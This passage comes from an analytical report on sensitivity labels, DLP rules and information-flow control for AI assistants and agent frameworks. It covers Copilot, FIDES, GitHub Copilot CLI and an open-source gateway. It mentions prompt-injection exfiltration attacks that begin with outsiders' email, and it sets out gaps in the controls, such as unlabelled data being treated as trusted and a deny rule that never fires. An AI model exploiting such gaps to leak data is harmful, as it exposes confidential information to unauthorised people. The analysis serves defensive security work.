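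New rules can also be slow to take effect. Microsoft says a change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, but Redmond (2026) found in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* that some took days. According to a later version of Microsoft's documentation, Word, Excel and PowerPoint check the rule only when a user opens a file, so a label added during editing doesn't affect Copilot in those apps until the file is reopened.

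Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, has a more serious gap because it checks whether the person asking may read its sources, but not whether the other members may. If Dana asked it about the Harlow contract in a channel that included Tom, it could show him what the lawyers wrote. Microsoft says the agent warns the person asking that this could happen. DLP rules can't prevent it because Channel Agent does not follow them.

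### Blocking email from outside

Another DLP rule selects emails by sender instead of by label. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes the rule, which is in preview and due for general release in late January 2027. It hides from Copilot all email sent from outside the organisation. It compares the sender's domain with the organisation's own, which amounts to a crude integrity label. Like Biba's strict policy, the rule forbids reading untrusted data at all.

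This rule would have stopped EchoLeak and the three ReLeak attacks, since all four began with an outsider's email. It would not have stopped Copilot from following the link in SearchLeak, though it would have hidden any sign-in codes that outside services had emailed to the employee. The rule would also prevent Copilot from using a supplier's emailed quotation. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros suggests applying it only to likely targets, such as executives. This seems sensible, but an attacker could still reach a lot through a project manager like Dana.

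### Whether a summary inherits the label

Since 1 July 2026, files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest-ranked label in the data it used. Kusenberg tested this in *Copilot Created the Document* (2026) by asking Copilot to turn a conversation about a fictional acquisition into a Word report. The report was labelled "Highly Confidential", though he had not chosen a label. Since early 2024, Copilot in Word had done something similar when a user drafted from a labelled file.

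This resembles Denning's join, but it depends on a single ranking. An administrator gives each label a priority number, and Microsoft says the highest number wins when there are several sources. A ranking works for "Internal" and "Confidential" but not for payroll and legal files, where neither group of readers contains the other. Suppose the payroll label has the higher priority, and Dana asks for a document that draws on both:

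| Method | Permitted readers of the new document |
|---|---|
| Join of the reader sets | {Dana, payroll staff} ∩ {Dana, lawyers} = {Dana} |
| Highest-priority label | {Dana, payroll staff} |

Under Microsoft's method, the label would let payroll staff read legal material if Dana sent them the document. A firm could create a stricter label for this combination, but someone would have to anticipate it and apply the label by hand.

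Dana can also replace the inherited label, or remove it if the firm doesn't require files to have one. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork users can do the same. A label that the user can change isn't mandatory access control, although it may still prevent careless mistakes.

Chat answers have less protection than files. Copilot displays the highest-ranked label beside an answer, but Kusenberg notes that it only informs the user and is not stored with the text. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* confirms that labels do not apply directly to prompts or responses. Microsoft also warns that if firms build their own agents without explicit requirements, each development team will decide for itself which label an output gets.

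### A correct label that the software ignored

On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails that their DLP rules should have excluded. Microsoft acknowledged the problem on 3 February in advisory CW1226324. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a "code issue" had let Copilot use labelled items in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected, and by 10 February Microsoft was deploying a fix across its servers. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that threads in those folders presumably also included incoming messages.

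Microsoft replied that the bug gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see" (quoted in Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). This is a fair answer to the charge that Copilot showed people each other's mail, but customers had set up DLP to keep certain text away from Copilot even when the user could read it. Once that text was in the context, Copilot could have put it into a document for someone else, and an attack like EchoLeak could have sent it outside the firm.

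The emails had the right labels and the rule named those labels, but the code that fetched mail from two folders didn't apply the rule. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros observed that testing the Sent Items folder would have been easy, since confidential messages often end up there. A single check where text enters the context would be safer than a separate check for each folder, because a programmer could forget one of the separate checks.

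### Google Workspace

Google also labels files automatically. In August 2026 it offered an open beta in which its Gemini model classifies files in Google Drive according to an administrator's instructions (Google, 2026). An older method, described in Google's help pages, trains a classifier on files that designated staff have labelled.

Gemini, like Copilot, can only open what its user can open. Promevo, a Google reseller, makes this point in slides from May 2025 and asks firms whether they have an oversharing problem. The slides list controls including DLP combined with rights management, and client-side encryption. These can restrict access to a file, but it is unclear whether a classification label by itself limits what Gemini may do with the text.

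### Information flow control for developers

Microsoft has released software that does check destinations. In May 2026 it added FIDES to Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. FIDES is the labelled loop that Costa and colleagues designed. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the feature as experimental, and developers have to switch it on.

This version has the usual two integrity labels but only three confidentiality levels: public, private and user identity, which is for personal data. Each tool can have a maximum confidentiality level for the data it accepts. This works well when an agent reads private files and posts to a public website, but not for Dana, because the legal memo and the sales files would both be private. An email tool that accepted private data would let the lawyers' price reach Tom. If the tool accepted only public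 data, it couldn't send the memo's contents even to the lawyers. Reader sets, which Costa and colleagues used, would separate Tom from the lawyers.

The default for missing labels is also risky. If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, Agent Framework treats them as trusted and public. A mail tool that failed to label the Sent Items folder would repeat the mistake in CW1226324, and every later check would approve the unlabelled text. Microsoft has asked developers whether the framework should treat unlabelled data as untrusted. The framework should probably also treat it as private, even though agents would then stop more often.

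GitHub's tool server attaches its labels only if the developer requests them. It marks everything in a private repository as trusted, which assumes that everyone who can write there is trustworthy. The Slack AI attack showed that this assumption is unsafe. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line assistant for programmers, has an experimental setting that enforces these labels. The setting keeps one label for the whole context and checks selected GitHub tools. As Microsoft acknowledged in June, it doesn't yet cover all tools or any other company's tool server.

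For tool servers without labels, Microsoft published an open-source gateway that sits between the agent and the server. It supports reader sets and already handles some of the tools that give agents access to Microsoft mail and Teams. Adding a new server takes more work. For each tool, someone must:

1. describe the structure of the tool's results;
2. write a function that works out their labels;
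3. write a policy for when the tool may run, or choose a ready-made one.

Many tool servers already provide simpler descriptions, such as whether a tool only reads data and whether it contacts the outside world. Microsoft suggests inferring labels from these, for instance by marking anything from the outside world as untrusted and anything behind a login as private. This would save a firm from writing hundreds of functions, but "private" would again not distinguish Tom from the lawyers.

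There is little public evidence that firms have adopted any of this since June. Microsoft's newer products for controlling agents take other approaches. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) describes features that assess each agent's risk and can then block its changes, shut it down or require a person to intervene. Microsoft also lets developers check an agent's prompts and responses against DLP policies. Such a check could catch a card number in a response, but it would need the source documents' labels to detect that a paragraph came from the legal memo.

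### One message to a Teams channel

Microsoft's June article includes a sample policy for an agent posting in a Teams channel. Each request to post carries two labels, one for the context that led to the request and one for the message. In the example, the message announces a model launch, its label lists two permitted readers, and the context is labeled untrusted.

The policy is a short piece of code with three possible outcomes:

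- **Allow.** The message goes out if the context is trusted. If it isn't, the software gets the list of channel members and removes the permitted readers from it. The message also goes out if nobody is left.
- **Ask.** If someone is left, the software tells the user who would gain access and waits for approval.
- **Deny.** The software refuses if none of the earlier rules applies.

Suppose Dana and one lawyer are the permitted readers, and the channel also includes Tom:

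{Dana, lawyer, Tom} − {Dana, lawyer} = {Tom}

The software would prompt Dana to choose whether to release the message to Tom. The check covers only the channel's current members, although people who join later can often read older messages.

The deny rule has almost no effect as written. The code prompts the user for approval whenever the number of people left is zero or more, which is always true, so it never refuses. A firm that wanted to block some messages even if the user approved them, such as salary data posted outside the personnel department, would have to add that rule itself.

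### Approval as declassification

When Dana approves the message to Tom, she declassifies it. Microsoft's article presents the policy as robust declassification, but the software asks for approval precisely when an outsider's text may have shaped the message. The policy prevents automatic release, but information can still leak if Dana approves the message without noticing a problem.

Microsoft argues in the same article that asking a person to approve every consequential action "scales poorly" and "erodes vigilance", and that labels let the software request approval only when it matters. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes a similar problem in an agent that looks after cloud services. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, so the team also moved control out of the model and into the surrounding software.

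Neither of Microsoft's articles on FIDES reports how often users see these prompts or how carefully they answer them. The experiments suggest that prompts could be frequent. If the checker in *SPA* had prompted the user instead of rejecting a plan, prompts would have appeared in about half the tasks. Office work may cause fewer prompts, particularly if most of it stays within one team. A firm could measure how carefully users answer by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that a careful user would refuse.

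The wording of the prompt probably matters too. The sample policy lists the account numbers of the people who would gain access, which would mean nothing to Dana. Agent Framework's prompt shows the tool and the label that caused the block, and Microsoft concedes that its approvals are "coarse". A better prompt would show that one sentence came from the legal memo, which Tom can't open. Software can't yet trace a sentence to its source, but the prompt could at least list the restricted documents in the context.

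Even with a clearer prompt, the person who wants to send the message would still decide whether it goes out. This is convenient and probably good enough for most office messages. But when a message contains the lawyers' lowest price, the firm would do better to send the approval request to the lawyers, as Myers and Liskov's decentralised labels would require.

### Products and formal requirements

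The formal models have four main requirements: all data must have a label, derived data must carry the join of its sources' labels, every sink must have a check, and someone must control declassification. The experimental tools check tool calls, but not the images and links in an assistant's answers.

| Product | Labels on all data | Join on derived data | Every sink checked | Declassification controlled |
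|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot with sensitivity labels and DLP | No. Many files have no label, and Copilot ignores some labels | Partly. New files get the highest-ranked label, and chat answers only display it | No. The rules mainly restrict what Copilot reads | No. Users can replace inherited labels |
| FIDES in Agent Framework (experimental) | Only where developers add them. Other data counts as public and trusted | Yes, but with three levels instead of reader sets | Only tools whose developers set limits | Partly. The software can block a call or ask the user |
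| GitHub Copilot CLI with GitHub's labels (experimental) | Only data from GitHub's tool server | Yes, with one label for the whole context | Only selected GitHub tools | Partly. The user decides when a call breaks a policy |
| Open-source gateway (prototype) | Only tools with labelling functions | Yes, including reader sets | Only tools with policies, in agents that enforce them | Partly. The policy's author chooses when to allow, ask or deny |
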